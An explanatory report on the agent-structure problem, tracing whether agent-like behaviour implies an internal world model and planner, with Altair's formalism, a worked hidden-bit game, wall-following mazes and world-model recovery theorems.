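# Intermediate targets and test cases for the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

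## The claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

The agent-structure problem is to determine when a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one. It belongs to agent foundations, a small and mostly theoretical field that studies what agents, goals and optimisation are. Agent-like behaviour here means reliably steering the environment towards a narrow set of outcomes across many circumstances. Agent-like structure means having a world model, a planning or search component and a representation of goals inside the system. An observer can judge the behaviour from outside but has to examine the mechanism or code to judge the structure.

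A system can behave like an agent without being structured like one. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by switching a heater on and off, but it contains little more than a sensor and a switch. A chess program works toward checkmate by searching through continuations many moves deep. A lookup table with an entry for every possible course of a chess game could play exactly the same moves without doing any search.

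Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, places the thermostat and the chess engine on a single scale of agency and then considers a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat calls for more heat and the room gets colder still. The thermostat succeeded only as long as the machinery around it stayed the same. A system that kept succeeding through many such rewirings would seem to need some record of which mechanism does what. The intuition behind the whole problem is that the wider the range of circumstances in which a system gets its result, the harder it is to explain the result without a model inside the system. Because of the chess table, this intuition is not yet an argument.

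*Agent structure problem*, a page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, explains why the answer matters for AI safety whether or not the implication holds. If it holds, performance alone puts a bound on how agentic a system is, and developers already train machine-learning systems to a measured level of performance. If it fails, systems can do well across a wide range of environments without being agents, and Dovetail infers that such systems would be less dangerous. This inference is the weaker part of the argument, since a computer worm can do a great deal of harm without planning anything.

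### From a question to a statement, 2019 to 2024

Older related ideas include Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system must in some sense be a model of it. Within agent foundations, the question dates from August 2019, when Scott Garrabrant asked in a short post on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He wanted definitions of the two terms that would make the implication true but not trivial, and he recognised that lookup tables would need separate treatment.

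Two years later, John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) made the question part of a research programme. A selection theorem is a result about the kinds of agent that natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. "Kind" covers the agent's main components, the inputs and outputs that connect them, and how the components are embedded in the underlying physical or computational system. Wentworth lists Garrabrant's question, almost word for word, among those that such theorems might answer.

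The classical results on the list of existing selection theorems do not settle it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a good example, because its statement is short. Take an agent that compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Suppose that it can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences contain no cycles, that small changes in probability never produce abrupt reversals, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion never changes which of them it prefers. Then there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

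Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where both sums run over all outcomes ω. To turn this into a selection theorem, one adds that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade its way round the cycle and end up poorer, so that competition should weed it out. The conclusion is that the survivors choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Nothing in the derivation places the function u inside the agent, and a stored list of choices can satisfy the axioms as well as a program that calculates expected values. Wentworth says as much in his own breakdown of these theorems: the utility function relates to the implementation only through equivalence of behaviour.

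A formulation that later work keeps returning to dates from 2022. Thomas Kwa wrote it down when he offered a cash prize for a proof, and Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, explained how he understood it. With one later correction it runs:

- Premise: a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their state space, that is, of the set of all conditions they could be in.
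- Conclusion: the system very probably has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the size of the model, its optimisation power or some similar quantity grows.

Kwa added that the conclusion is about structure, not behaviour. The phrase "very probably" allows for the occasional program that does well by luck. Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a component that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. The world model is a data structure that represents the world and can be queried by the search process. Goals are therefore an input to the search in the 2022 version, and Kwa's conclusion does not count them as a separate part.

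The correction added the word "robustly". Wentworth had meant to include it but noticed it was missing only when a commenter, Thane Ruthenis, proposed it. The discussion under Wentworth's post gives counterexamples to the version without it. A black hole pulls distant matter into a small set of states, but has neither a model nor a plan. A pathogen steers a whole population towards coughing. A computer with a script for an undisclosed software flaw takes over machines across the internet, though the script models nothing. Adam Jermyn answered that the last two succeed only until immune systems adapt or somebody patches the flaw, whereas a planner would look for another way in. Ruthenis's example of a system that should satisfy the premise was a thermostat that holds its temperature even while a hostile civilisation tries to cool the room.

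Requiring robustness rules out the pathogen and the script, but the requirement is vague until a theorem states which disturbances a system must withstand. It works less well for another example from the same discussion, Alex Flint's case of an animal species that spreads into new territory and changes it along the way. Natural selection shaped those animals and is hard to stop, but it is unclear whether it has a world model. The animals' DNA fits their surroundings, which is a model of a kind, and selection carries out something like a very short-sighted search. Jermyn found this the most confusing of the examples and suspected that "world model" and "planning" might be the wrong concepts. Agent-like structure is therefore loosely defined, as is agent-like behaviour.

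Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, reported on a few months' work by a small team and gave the description of an agent that most of the later discussion can use. It has three parts:

- a world model, which starts out ignorant of which world it is in and updates as observations arrive;
- a planning module, which comes up with candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes;
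- a representation of values, which determines which predicted outcome is the preferred one, after which the system takes the corresponding action.

This sounds like maximising expected utility, but Altair intends a wider family of structures that resemble the ideal maximiser and still perform robustly well. He offered the description as a working hypothesis. His post supplied a framework for the claim, but most of the objects in it had no definition yet. He therefore wrote that there was not even a conjecture, let alone a theorem, because a conjecture is a mathematical statement with a truth value. Dovetail's page uses the phrase "pre-formal conjecture" for the same situation.

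### The basic terms

Altair uses the word "policy" for anything that maps observations to actions, whatever its internal structure, so a policy may or may not be an agent. Everything outside the policy is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, which is a complete description of its condition at that moment. The policy receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment moves to a new state.

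The hidden-bit game illustrates these terms. Somebody fixes a bit, 0 or 1, and hides it from the player. In every round the player guesses the bit and then learns whether the guess was right. The state is the bit, the actions are the two guesses, and the observation is the verdict "right" or "wrong". One policy is "always guess 0". Another is "guess 0 first, then keep guessing 0 if that was right, or switch to 1 for good if it was wrong".

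In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state, the current action and chance. The transition model, often written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The textbook version also attaches a reward to each step, but several of the theorems on this problem replace the reward with a list of goals on which the policy is scored. An environment is fully observed if the policy receives the whole state. It is partially observed if the policy receives only a signal that depends on the state, and this case is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A policy for a POMDP can base its choice on the entire history of observations and actions, and it often has to. The hidden-bit game is partially observed because no single verdict reveals the bit, and a player who forgets the first guess cannot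 use the first verdict.

Regret measures how far a policy's performance falls short of the best possible. If both values of the bit are equally likely and the game lasts N rounds, the switching policy is right half the time in the first round and always afterwards. It averages N − ½ correct guesses, and no policy can do better. "Always guess 0" averages N/2, so its regret is (N − 1)/2, or 4.5 correct guesses in a game of ten rounds. Levine defines regret as this difference. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead divides the difference by the best achievable value, giving δ = 1 − V/V\*, where V is the value the policy achieves and V\* is the optimum. In the ten-round game, δ is about 0.47. The choice of scale matters for any theorem stated in terms of "regret at most δ".

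### What a partial target is for

A general theorem may be many years off, and the general claim may be false. A partial target is a restricted setting, a weaker theorem or a test case whose solution would count as a step towards the general result. Wentworth expected most selection theorems in the short to medium term to deal with one aspect of agents each, and thought a few fundamental theorems might unify them later. Altair recommended proving or disproving much simpler versions of the claim.

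It is easy to state simpler versions of the claim, but hard to know which would lead to progress on the general one. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (Winter Cross, 2026) considers policies that are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite number of internal states, and lets the environment grow. If a policy's total success grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action, its state diagram must contain at least two separate loops. Like the general claim, this result has a premise about behaviour and a conclusion about internal structure. But two loops are very little structure, and Cross calls them "a long way" from an agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) shows that if a policy is competent at enough multi-step goals, an outsider can compute the environment's transition model from the policy's choices.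 A transition model is much richer than two loops, and an agent ought to have one. But the computation uses only the policy's choices, so it doesn't establish whether the model exists as a separate component inside the policy.

If researchers agreed beforehand on what a first step must deliver, they could judge which of these is the bigger step towards the general claim, and so could an outsider with no stake in either approach. Without such an agreement, each result can count as progress by its own standard, and a field can prove theorems for years without finding out whether it is getting closer to the general claim.

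Searches for this report found no agreed set of partial targets for this problem. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, the forum's index page on the topic, listed eight posts as of its last edit in March 2026, and none of them is a list of milestones or test cases. Dovetail's page lists none either. Levine ends his section on agency with an open problem for mathematicians, but that problem, how many sampled choices one needs to recover a world model, is about behaviour. Two web searches by topic and two searches of preprints also found no such list. The search was limited and could easily have missed one in a workshop report or a private research agenda.

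Work has continued without a list. Nayebi proves a series of new selection theorems, some for partially observed environments. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, a schedule from early 2026, lists Cross's automata alongside Santiago Cifuentes's extension of the model-recovery theorem. But the field lacks a common measure for such results. One likely reason is that its basic objects are still unsettled. *Deconfusion*, another page on the site that hosts Dovetail's account, calls agent foundations pre-paradigmatic and says that its researchers are still very confused about how to think about the things they hope to define.

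A contribution to *What's next for the field of agent foundations* argues that Shannon, Darwin and Faraday began with open-ended exploration, and that emphasising narrow, concrete problems before anyone knows what the subject is encourages the wrong kind of conceptual research. This concern applies here, because a target stated in terms of "search" or "world model" would assume concepts that the example of natural selection put in doubt. The concern is strongest for a fixed list of targets that everybody must work from. The risk is much smaller if a target states its own definitions and people can drop it when those definitions turn out badly, and its failure would at least show which definition to change.

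## Writing a partial target as a precise statement

To prove or refute a claim about agents, one must first settle which policies it covers, which environments they run in, how to score them and what counts as structure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* provides a template with a blank for each of these choices. Altair calls it a loose formalism. He specifies what kind of object goes in each blank, such as a set or a function, but mostly leaves open which one. Filling in all the blanks yields a partial target.

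### Policy, environment and score

Time runs in discrete steps. The environment has a set S of possible states, and the policy has a set M of internal states, which are its memory. For simplicity, every observation and every action is a single bit. Four functions drive the system:

- obs(s) is the observation that the policy receives when the environment is in state s;
- Φ_π(m, o) is the new memory state of a policy that was in memory state m and received observation o;
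- act(m) is the action that the policy takes in memory state m;
- Φ_env(s, a) is the state that follows when the policy takes action a in environment state s.

One full cycle applies them in that order:

s_next = Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s)))).

Altair separates the state from the observation because the score depends on the state, while the policy receives only the observation. The formalism also separates the policy from the environment, so that the environment can affect the policy only through observations. Real agents are part of the world they act on, and work on "embedded agency" tries to account for this. Altair leaves embeddedness out because it would make the problem much harder, and because he wants to understand what an agent is, not how to build a perfect one.

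The next two blanks are the environment class, ENV, and the policy class, POL. All environments in ENV share the same set of states, so results in one can be compared with results in another. The members of POL have to be descriptions of mechanisms, not just mappings from observations to actions, because two mechanisms with the same mapping can differ in structure. A commenter on *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* (2024), a post from the same project, gives the example of a closed box with a red button and a wire that carries current while somebody holds the button down. The box may contain a simple switch, or it may send a radio signal to a nearby receiver, where a second circuit does some computations and signals back to the box to turn the current on. The post's author replied that timing might distinguish the two, but accepted that behaviour implies structure only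 under some assumption about what could be inside, which in Altair's formalism is the choice of POL.

Every policy then runs in every environment. Each run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the environment goes through, and the trajectories are the only evidence of agent-like behaviour. A function perf(π, t) condenses all the trajectories of policy π up to time t into one number. Altair leaves this function open, apart from suggesting that a policy whose outcomes are all worse than another's should score lower. His most natural candidate is expected utility, which gives each state a value and each environment a probability, then takes the average. An infinite environment class can't have uniform probabilities, so he would weight the environments by something like their description length. Scoring policies by expected utility doesn't assume they have agent-like structure, because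 a policy can do well on a utility function without representing it, or while pursuing a different function that is similar enough.

### The filter, its two snags and the limit

The score makes it possible to discard weak policies. For a time t and a threshold r, the survivors are

POL(t, r) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r}.

Lookup tables can be among these policies, because any behaviour over a finite time can be written out as a table. Altair therefore adds a cap n on the length of a policy's description, which gives POL(t, r, n). Tables grow so fast with t that a fixed cap eventually excludes them. A shorter program with the same behaviour has to exploit some regularity in that behaviour, and he hopes this regularity is the structure he is looking for.

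He expects the surviving policies to look more like agents as t and r increase and n decreases. Agents should outperform rules of thumb over a longer run (larger t). A higher threshold r should remove more of the policies that are not agents, and a tighter cap n should remove tables and programs that succeed by luck.

Both the cap n and the threshold r can be too strict. If n is too small, the cap excludes every good policy, so Altair keeps n at least as large as the length of π_agent, a policy that is an agent under whatever definition one has adopted. If r is too high, no policy passes the filter. A policy that outputs one bit per step can have produced only 2^t different action sequences by time t, so for a fixed t there are finitely many possible scores, and some thresholds lie above all of them. "Every policy that scores at least r is an agent" would then be vacuously true, because no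 policy scores that high. Altair therefore replaces the threshold with δ, the allowed shortfall from ideal performance, which is a form of regret.

Both repairs rely on his assumption, which he qualifies with "presumably", that the policy with the most agent structure also has ideal performance, at least in the long run. If the best agent in POL falls short of the ideal by some fixed amount, the set may again be empty when δ is small enough.

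The last blank is a function struct that assigns each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. An ideal agent gets 1, a lookup table perhaps 0, and most policies something close to 0. How to measure this is the hardest of the open choices, and Altair doesn't attempt it in the post. With struct in place, the target reads:

for every π in POL(t, δ, n), struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

In practical terms, a developer would report the number of parameters in a model, how long it ran and how well it did, and the theorem would return the least amount of agent structure it could have. Everything depends on ε. If ε is always 1, the statement is true and useless. The strongest version requires that, for every n, ε goes to 0 as t goes to infinity and δ goes to 0. (Altair's own formula sends δ to infinity. That would suit a rising threshold, but a shortfall has to shrink.)

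A limit in two variables can fail to exist because its value depends on how the variables approach their limits. Altair therefore also considers weaker versions, in which δ stays fixed while t grows, or t stays fixed while the performance requirement becomes stricter. He allows that all of them may be false, because a family of policies might perform perfectly in the limit and have no agent structure. The limit could also involve other quantities, such as the size of the environment class or the distance between the policy and the part of the world it has to steer.

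The theorem would give only a lower bound on a system's agent-like structure. When a commenter asked about agents hidden inside a policy, Altair answered that such an agent would go undetected if it didn't affect performance during the measured interval. A low bound would therefore not show that a system contains no agents.

### Four weaker theorems

Besides the limit statement, Altair lists four results that one might prove. The value of proving or refuting them varies a good deal.

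**Policies that do better than average have a positive amount of agent-like structure.** A proof would show that even policies slightly better than chance have some structure, though the amount could be negligible. A single structureless policy that beats the average would refute the claim, and such policies are easy to find in lopsided environments. Suppose that the hidden bit is 0 in 60 per cent of games. "Always guess 0" then gets 6 of 10 right on average, while a policy class that treats the two guesses alike averages 5. A better baseline is the best policy that ignores its observations. Cross's theorem on finite automata has a similar baseline in its premise, which compares a policy with every policy that always takes the same action.

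**The only optimal policy is the one with agent structure.** Dovetail's page on the agent-structure problem argues that a positive answer would be strong evidence that the definition of "agent" used in the proof is a natural one. That argument is strongest for this statement, because the theorem would single out one structure. It would not, however, cover systems that perform very well without being optimal, which are the ones people build. A second optimal policy with a different structure would refute the theorem. A lookup table that copies the optimal policy's actions is such a policy, so the theorem can hold only if the allowed programs are restricted to exclude it.

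**Agent structure is formally undecidable.** On the usual reading, proving this means showing that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has agent structure. Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly. It rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, but agent structure depends on how the program computes that function, so two programs with identical outputs can differ in it.

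Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that controlling an intelligent machine is impossible in general, because a solution would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) finds that Rice's theorem can't in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being intelligent, contained or moral, so deciding such traits is not necessarily impossible.

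Even if detecting agent structure were proved undecidable, the limit statement would remain open. Mathematicians can prove that every program of a certain kind stops, although no procedure decides this for all programs. Similarly, every high-scoring policy might have agent structure even if no procedure can detect it in all programs. Refuting undecidability would require supplying a detector, which may be more useful for safety than the theorem.

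**Well-performing policies end up containing a model of the particular environment they are in.** Altair describes an agent as having a world model, planning and values, so proving this claim would establish only the first of the three parts. Refuting it would matter more, because if some class of environments and policies contains an excellent policy without any model, the full claim is also false for that class.

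Researchers have come closest to this form. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) state a version of it exactly in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their environment is fully observed and has k states and m actions. A policy assigns one fixed action to each state, so there are m^k policies. An observer starts out considering all transition models equally likely, then learns which policy maximises a given reward in the actual environment. The reward varies with the state. The question is how much learning the policy tells the observer about the environment.

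The answer is exactly k log₂ m bits, and the proof has two steps. First, environments in which two policies tie for the best score make up a negligible fraction of the space, so almost every environment has a single best policy. Second, all policies are best in equally large parts of the space. Given two policies and an environment in which one of them is best, we can swap the consequences of their actions in each state where they differ. This makes the other policy best and leaves volumes unchanged. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the space to one of m^k equal parts. With ten states and two actions, the best policy gives 10 bits about an environment with 180 free probabilities.

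That is a small part of a world model, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form it takes inside the policy. Their policies are lists of actions, the least structure a policy can have. The result also requires exact optimality. Their open questions include how much information remains when performance is only within δ of the best, and how the result extends to policies with memory and to partially observed environments.

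Their theorem needs only one reward. *General agents contain world models*, by contrast, assumes competence at a wide range of goals and from that recovers a far more complete model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this stronger kind of result to partially observed environments and partly random policies.

### The hidden-bit game with every blank filled in

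The hidden-bit game is an example invented for this report. It is small enough that a reader can fill in every blank and check the outcome by hand.

- **Environments:** there are two, world 0 and world 1, and they are equally likely. In world 0 the hidden bit is 0, and in world 1 it is 1.
- **States and observations:** the state is the latest verdict, "right" or "wrong", and the policy reads it as one bit per round. A guess a in world j leads to "right" if a = j and to "wrong" otherwise.
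- **Time:** t is ten rounds.
- **Policies:** POL contains all machines with two memory states, a fixed start state and one guess attached to each state. The first guess comes from the start state, before the machine has read anything. After each verdict, the machine moves to a state that depends on its current state and the verdict.
- **Score:** perf is the number of correct guesses, averaged over the two worlds.
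- **Structure:** struct is 1 if the machine holds the bit, meaning that from the second round on it is always in one state in world 0 and in the other state in world 1. Otherwise struct is 0.

The previous section treated the bit as part of the state, which made the game partially observed. This section describes the same game with the bit determining which of two environments the policy is in. The policy then observes the whole state, but not which environment it is in.

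Machines of this kind are standard in work on partially observed environments. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) call them finite policy graphs in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*. Each node has an action, and exactly one arrow leaves it for each possible observation. Here there are two nodes with two possible guesses each, which gives 4 combinations. There are four arrows, one for each pair of node and verdict, and each can lead to either node, which gives 16 combinations. The total is 4 × 16 = 64 machines. Six yes-or-no choices specify each machine, so its description is six bits long. A lookup table for the same ten rounds would need 1,023 entries, one for every sequence of verdicts that could precede a guess.

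By the formulas in the previous section, a constant policy averages 5 correct guesses in ten rounds, and the best possible average is 9.5.

To find the machines that reach 9.5, call the start state A and the other state B, and suppose that A guesses 0. In world 0 the first verdict is "right", and the machine has to keep guessing 0. In world 1 the first verdict is "wrong", and the machine has to guess 1 from then on. B must therefore guess 1, and three arrows are fixed: A stays in A after "right", A moves to B after "wrong", and B stays in B after "right". The arrow from B after "wrong" is free, because the machine enters B only in world 1, where B's guess is correct. With two options for this arrow and two for the first guess, 4 of the 64 machines reach the best possible score, and all 4 keep a right guess and switch after a wrong one.

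Working through the other machines in the same way gives the complete count:

| Average score | Machines | Of these, hold the bit | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 4 | 4 | Keep a right guess; switch for good after a wrong one |
| 7.5 | 4 | 0 | Switch after a wrong guess, but go back to the first guess once the new one is right |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | Switch after round one regardless; afterwards leave the new guess for one round whenever it is wrong |
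| 5 | 44 | 8 | Make guesses that do not depend on the verdicts |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Switch after round one regardless; afterwards leave the new guess for one round whenever it is right |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0 | Keep the first guess while it is wrong; leave it for one round whenever it is right |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Keep a wrong guess; drop a right one for good |

Both of Altair's problems are easy to reproduce. Limiting the machines to one state leaves only the constant policies, which fall 4.5 short of the best score. If we require an average of 10, no machine qualifies.

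The table also proves a small selection theorem. Of the 64 machines, 16 hold the bit. If the allowed shortfall δ is less than 2, only the four winners qualify, and all of them hold it. So ε is 0 for δ below 2 and 1 from δ = 2 on. This is because a machine that is right in both worlds in the same round must guess differently in them, and since the guess depends only on the memory state, the memory states must differ too. The converse is false, since eight machines hold the bit but always make the same guess, and the four worst machines use it to choose the wrong guess.

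Playing longer makes the theorem stronger. With two rounds, the machines in the 7.5 row do as well as the winners, at 1.5 correct guesses. Over N rounds, the runners-up average roughly three quarters of N and score at least (N − 2)/4 below the winners, so for any fixed δ, a game of more than 4δ + 2 rounds leaves only the four winners. The version of Altair's limit in which δ stays fixed and t grows is therefore true in this game.

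Altair's four weaker forms have mixed results here. Ten machines beat the average of 5, which is also the mean score of all 64. All ten respond to the verdicts, because a machine that makes the same guesses in both worlds is right in exactly one world each round and so averages exactly 5. But only four hold the bit. So "better than average implies some structure" is true if responding to evidence counts as structure, and false under the stricter definition above.

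The claim that there is a single optimal policy is false, because four machines tie for the best score. They differ partly in an arrow that no game uses, and that difference cannot affect any score.

Undecidability doesn't arise, because one can inspect all 64 machines. It wouldn't arise for larger finite classes either, but inspection soon becomes impractical, because there are 5,832 such machines with three states and 1,048,576 with four. Meuleau and colleagues show that finding the best deterministic policy graph of a given size is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

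The fourth form is true here, but in a different sense from the theorem of Harwood and colleagues. In their setting, each environment has its own best policy, so an observer can learn about the environment from which policy is best. In the hidden-bit game, the same machine wins in both worlds, so an observer can't learn the bit from which machine is playing and has to look at the machine's memory after the first verdict. Altair's formalism scores one policy across a class of environments, so "contains a model of the particular environment" has to refer to what the policy learns while it runs.

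### A model without a planner

The winning machine stores the one bit there is to know about the world, but it does not plan. Altair's talk *What "structure" is and why it matters* (2024) describes an ideal agent as a procedure: start with beliefs about all possible worlds, update them on each observation, work out the consequences of every action in every world, calculate each action's expected utility, and take the action with the highest. A program could play the hidden-bit game this way. Before the first round, it would value each guess at ½ and break the tie in favour of 0. After "wrong", it would be certain that the bit is 1, value a guess of 0 at 0 and a guess of 1 at 1, and guess 1. Its guesses would match a winning machine's in every round, but the machine has one guess attached to each state and compares nothing. Changing the machine's goal would also require rewiring it, whereas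 Wentworth's search process takes the goal as an input.

*When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* finds the same thing in a similar setting. The environment's state is a number, and one of two buttons increases it. A policy has to bring the number to a particular value without knowing in advance which button is which. The post concludes that a policy of reasonable size must remember what the buttons do, but can act by reflex once it has learned this.

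*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a looser standard, under which a machine can justifiably be interpreted as a rational agent with beliefs and goals if its states are correctly updated probabilistic beliefs and its outputs are the optimal actions. For the hidden-bit game, such a machine would have three states: undecided, certain of 0 and certain of 1. The winning machine needs only two because it makes the same guess when undecided as when certain of its first guess. The three-state machine is an agent by this standard, although it has no more of a planner than the two-state one. The game can't settle which standard is better, but it shows that the definition of struct must specify whether a planner has to exist as a working part or whether optimal responses to beliefs are enough.

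If the full limit statement requires a planner, it is false for this game. The winning machine has a shortfall of zero at every t, so no tightening of δ excludes it. The length cap doesn't exclude it either, since any cap that admits an explicit planner also admits a six-bit machine. The cap excludes lookup tables because they are long, but it can't exclude a short rule that works. The hidden-bit game therefore tests for a world model but not for an agent. A target that tests for planning needs environments where no short rule of this kind does well.

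## Choosing environments and a test of competence

Altair uses mazes to show how an environment class can be too easy to test planning, even though people often solve mazes by working out a route. Suppose that no maze in the class contains a loop, so that exactly one route connects any two places, and that a policy succeeds if it ever reaches the exit. The rule "stay against the left wall" then succeeds in every maze, although nothing about it is agent-like.

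### The wall-following rule

It is easier to see why the rule works if the maze is divided into square cells. In each cell the walker turns left if it can, otherwise goes straight on, and otherwise turns right. In a dead end it turns round. Suppose a maze has five cells: a crossing, the start to the south of it, dead ends to the west and north, and the exit to the east. The walker enters the crossing from the south and turns left into the western dead end. It comes back heading east, so the northern dead end is now on its left, and it goes there next. It comes back heading south, turns left again and reaches the exit on its sixth move, whereas the shortest route takes two.

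In any loop-free maze, the only way out of a side branch is the opening through which the walker entered, and the rule takes it through every cell of the branch before it leaves. The walker therefore passes through each opening once in each direction before its tour repeats. A loop-free maze of n cells has n − 1 openings, so the tour takes 2(n − 1) moves. The last move only returns the walker to the start, so it reaches the exit within 2n − 3 moves, wherever the exit is. The walker only needs to see which sides are open relative to the way it is facing. It keeps no record of the maze and never compares routes.

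The rule can fail in a maze with a single loop. Suppose eight cells form a ring around a ninth, which contains the exit and opens onto the middle of one side of the ring. A walker going clockwise has the outer wall on its left. At the opening it can go straight on, so it never turns right into the ninth cell, and it circles forever, passing the exit once every eight moves. But adding mazes with loops to the class does not fix the target, because a walker that picks an open side at random will, given unlimited time, reach the exit of any finite maze with probability 1.

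The score has to change too. Counting moves penalises the random walker, but it hardly penalises the wall-follower on a first visit, because any policy that doesn't know where the exit is has to explore. Counting moves over repeated visits to the same maze does separate policies that remember the way from those that don't. Over N visits to the five-cell maze, the wall-follower needs 6N moves, while a policy that explores once and then remembers the way needs 2N + 4. But that policy only has to remember "turn right at the crossing". If the start and the exit change between visits, and the policy is told beforehand where the exit is, it needs either something like a map or a table of routes for every pair of start and exit. The policy class has to exclude the table.

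### Finite worlds, fully and partially observed

Most existing theorems concern finite decision processes. *General agents contain world models* assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a way to get from every state to every other. The last assumption means that no region is permanently cut off, so a policy can carry out the test tasks from any starting point, as Nayebi explains. In these environments, competence at enough multi-step goals determines the transition model.

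A test of competence needs some goals that take more than one step to reach. Richens and colleagues prove that even if a policy is optimal for every goal it must reach in its next step, its choices put no useful bound on any transition probability. If it chooses action a over action b, a is at least as likely as b to reach the goal, but the probability under a could still be anything from 0 to 1. Nayebi adds that a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control.

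Some longer goals are just as easy to achieve. A policy that moves at random will eventually reach any given state with probability 1 anywhere in this class. Making a single reward more complicated reveals no more about the environment, because Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, prove their k log₂ m result for every reward that is not constant. Learning more from this class requires testing the policy on many goals.

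In a partially observed environment, randomness can also take the place of memory. Cifuentes gives an example with three states, the first two of which look identical. To reach the third state, a policy has to take one action in the first state and a different one in the second. A deterministic policy that reacts only to its latest observation repeats the same action and never arrives. A policy that chooses between the two actions at random eventually arrives with probability 1. With a limit of two steps, the random policy would succeed only a quarter of the time, whereas a policy that counts its steps would always succeed, also without a model.

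In Cifuentes's extension of the model-recovery theorem to this class, the test goals offer a choice between two bets on how often a given action in a given state will lead to a particular next state. The first move commits the policy to one of the bets, and moving at random is optimal from then on, so only the first move requires knowledge of the environment. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the theorem false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. The goals also refer to hidden states, so a policy can achieve a goal without any sign that it has. If the goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, an optimal policy would not need to know anything about the world.

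Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also assume that the environment can return to its start, so that an observer can recreate a history and test the agent again. They recover a model of how observations follow one another. Other results in partially observed environments, including Nayebi's, concern what a policy's memory must distinguish.

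### All computable environments

The broadest class in use comes from a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. It contains every environment that a program can compute, provided that the total reward stays finite, and it gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on a fixed universal computer. Each additional bit of length halves an environment's weight.

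The best possible policy for this score is AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts rewards by weighing all computable environments as the score does and then picks the best action. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this holds if AIXI and the score use the same universal computer. The result shows that something with a model and a planner is optimal, whereas the agent-structure problem is whether whatever scores well must have them. AIXI is also uncomputable. Alex Flint remarks in the discussion under Wentworth's post that a computable approximation connected to real sensors and motors would be too slow to do much of interest.

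Despite its breadth, this class can be as easy as the mazes. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance in the rest almost completely determines the score. A policy made only for those simpler environments would score close to the maximum. The choice of universal computer matters even more. Hibbard showed that for any environment, some universal computer makes every policy's score depend almost entirely on its performance in that environment. Suppose, for example, that the one-digit program "1" produces a loop-free maze with a reward at the exit, and every other program begins with twenty zeros. The maze has weight ½, and all other environments together have at most about a millionth, so the wall-follower scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*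 (2015) that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it starts from a badly chosen prior.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of this measure, because any such property would either depend on arbitrary choices in the definition or be weak enough to hold for all of them. The same would apply to a selection theorem for the class. Altair wants weights that an agent could reasonably anticipate and considers uncomputable ones somewhat unfair, and K is uncomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes using Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior instead, which favours environments that are quick to compute. That would make the weights more reasonable, but it wouldn't by itself stop a simple rule from doing well in the environments with the most weight.

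### Wentworth's minimum and Altair's simpler versions

Wentworth requires a solution to use a framework that could plausibly represent the everyday world. This rules out fully observed decision processes, which have no hidden state, and state machines with fewer than exponentially many states. He doesn't specify what the number should be exponential in, but the natural reading is the number of parts in the world. A room with 300 switches, for example, has 2^300 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The framework can leave out quantum mechanics, which is not central to everyday life.

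Mazes and the hidden-bit game fall far short of this minimum. Finite partially observed environments have hidden states and can be any size, but the model-recovery theorems scale badly because they involve computing a separate probability for every combination of state, action and next state. Twenty switches give about a million states, and therefore about a trillion pairs of states for each action. The test goals also require the policy to return to the same state many times, which in practice never happens in the room with 300 switches. The theorems would still be true there, but no real system could satisfy their premise.

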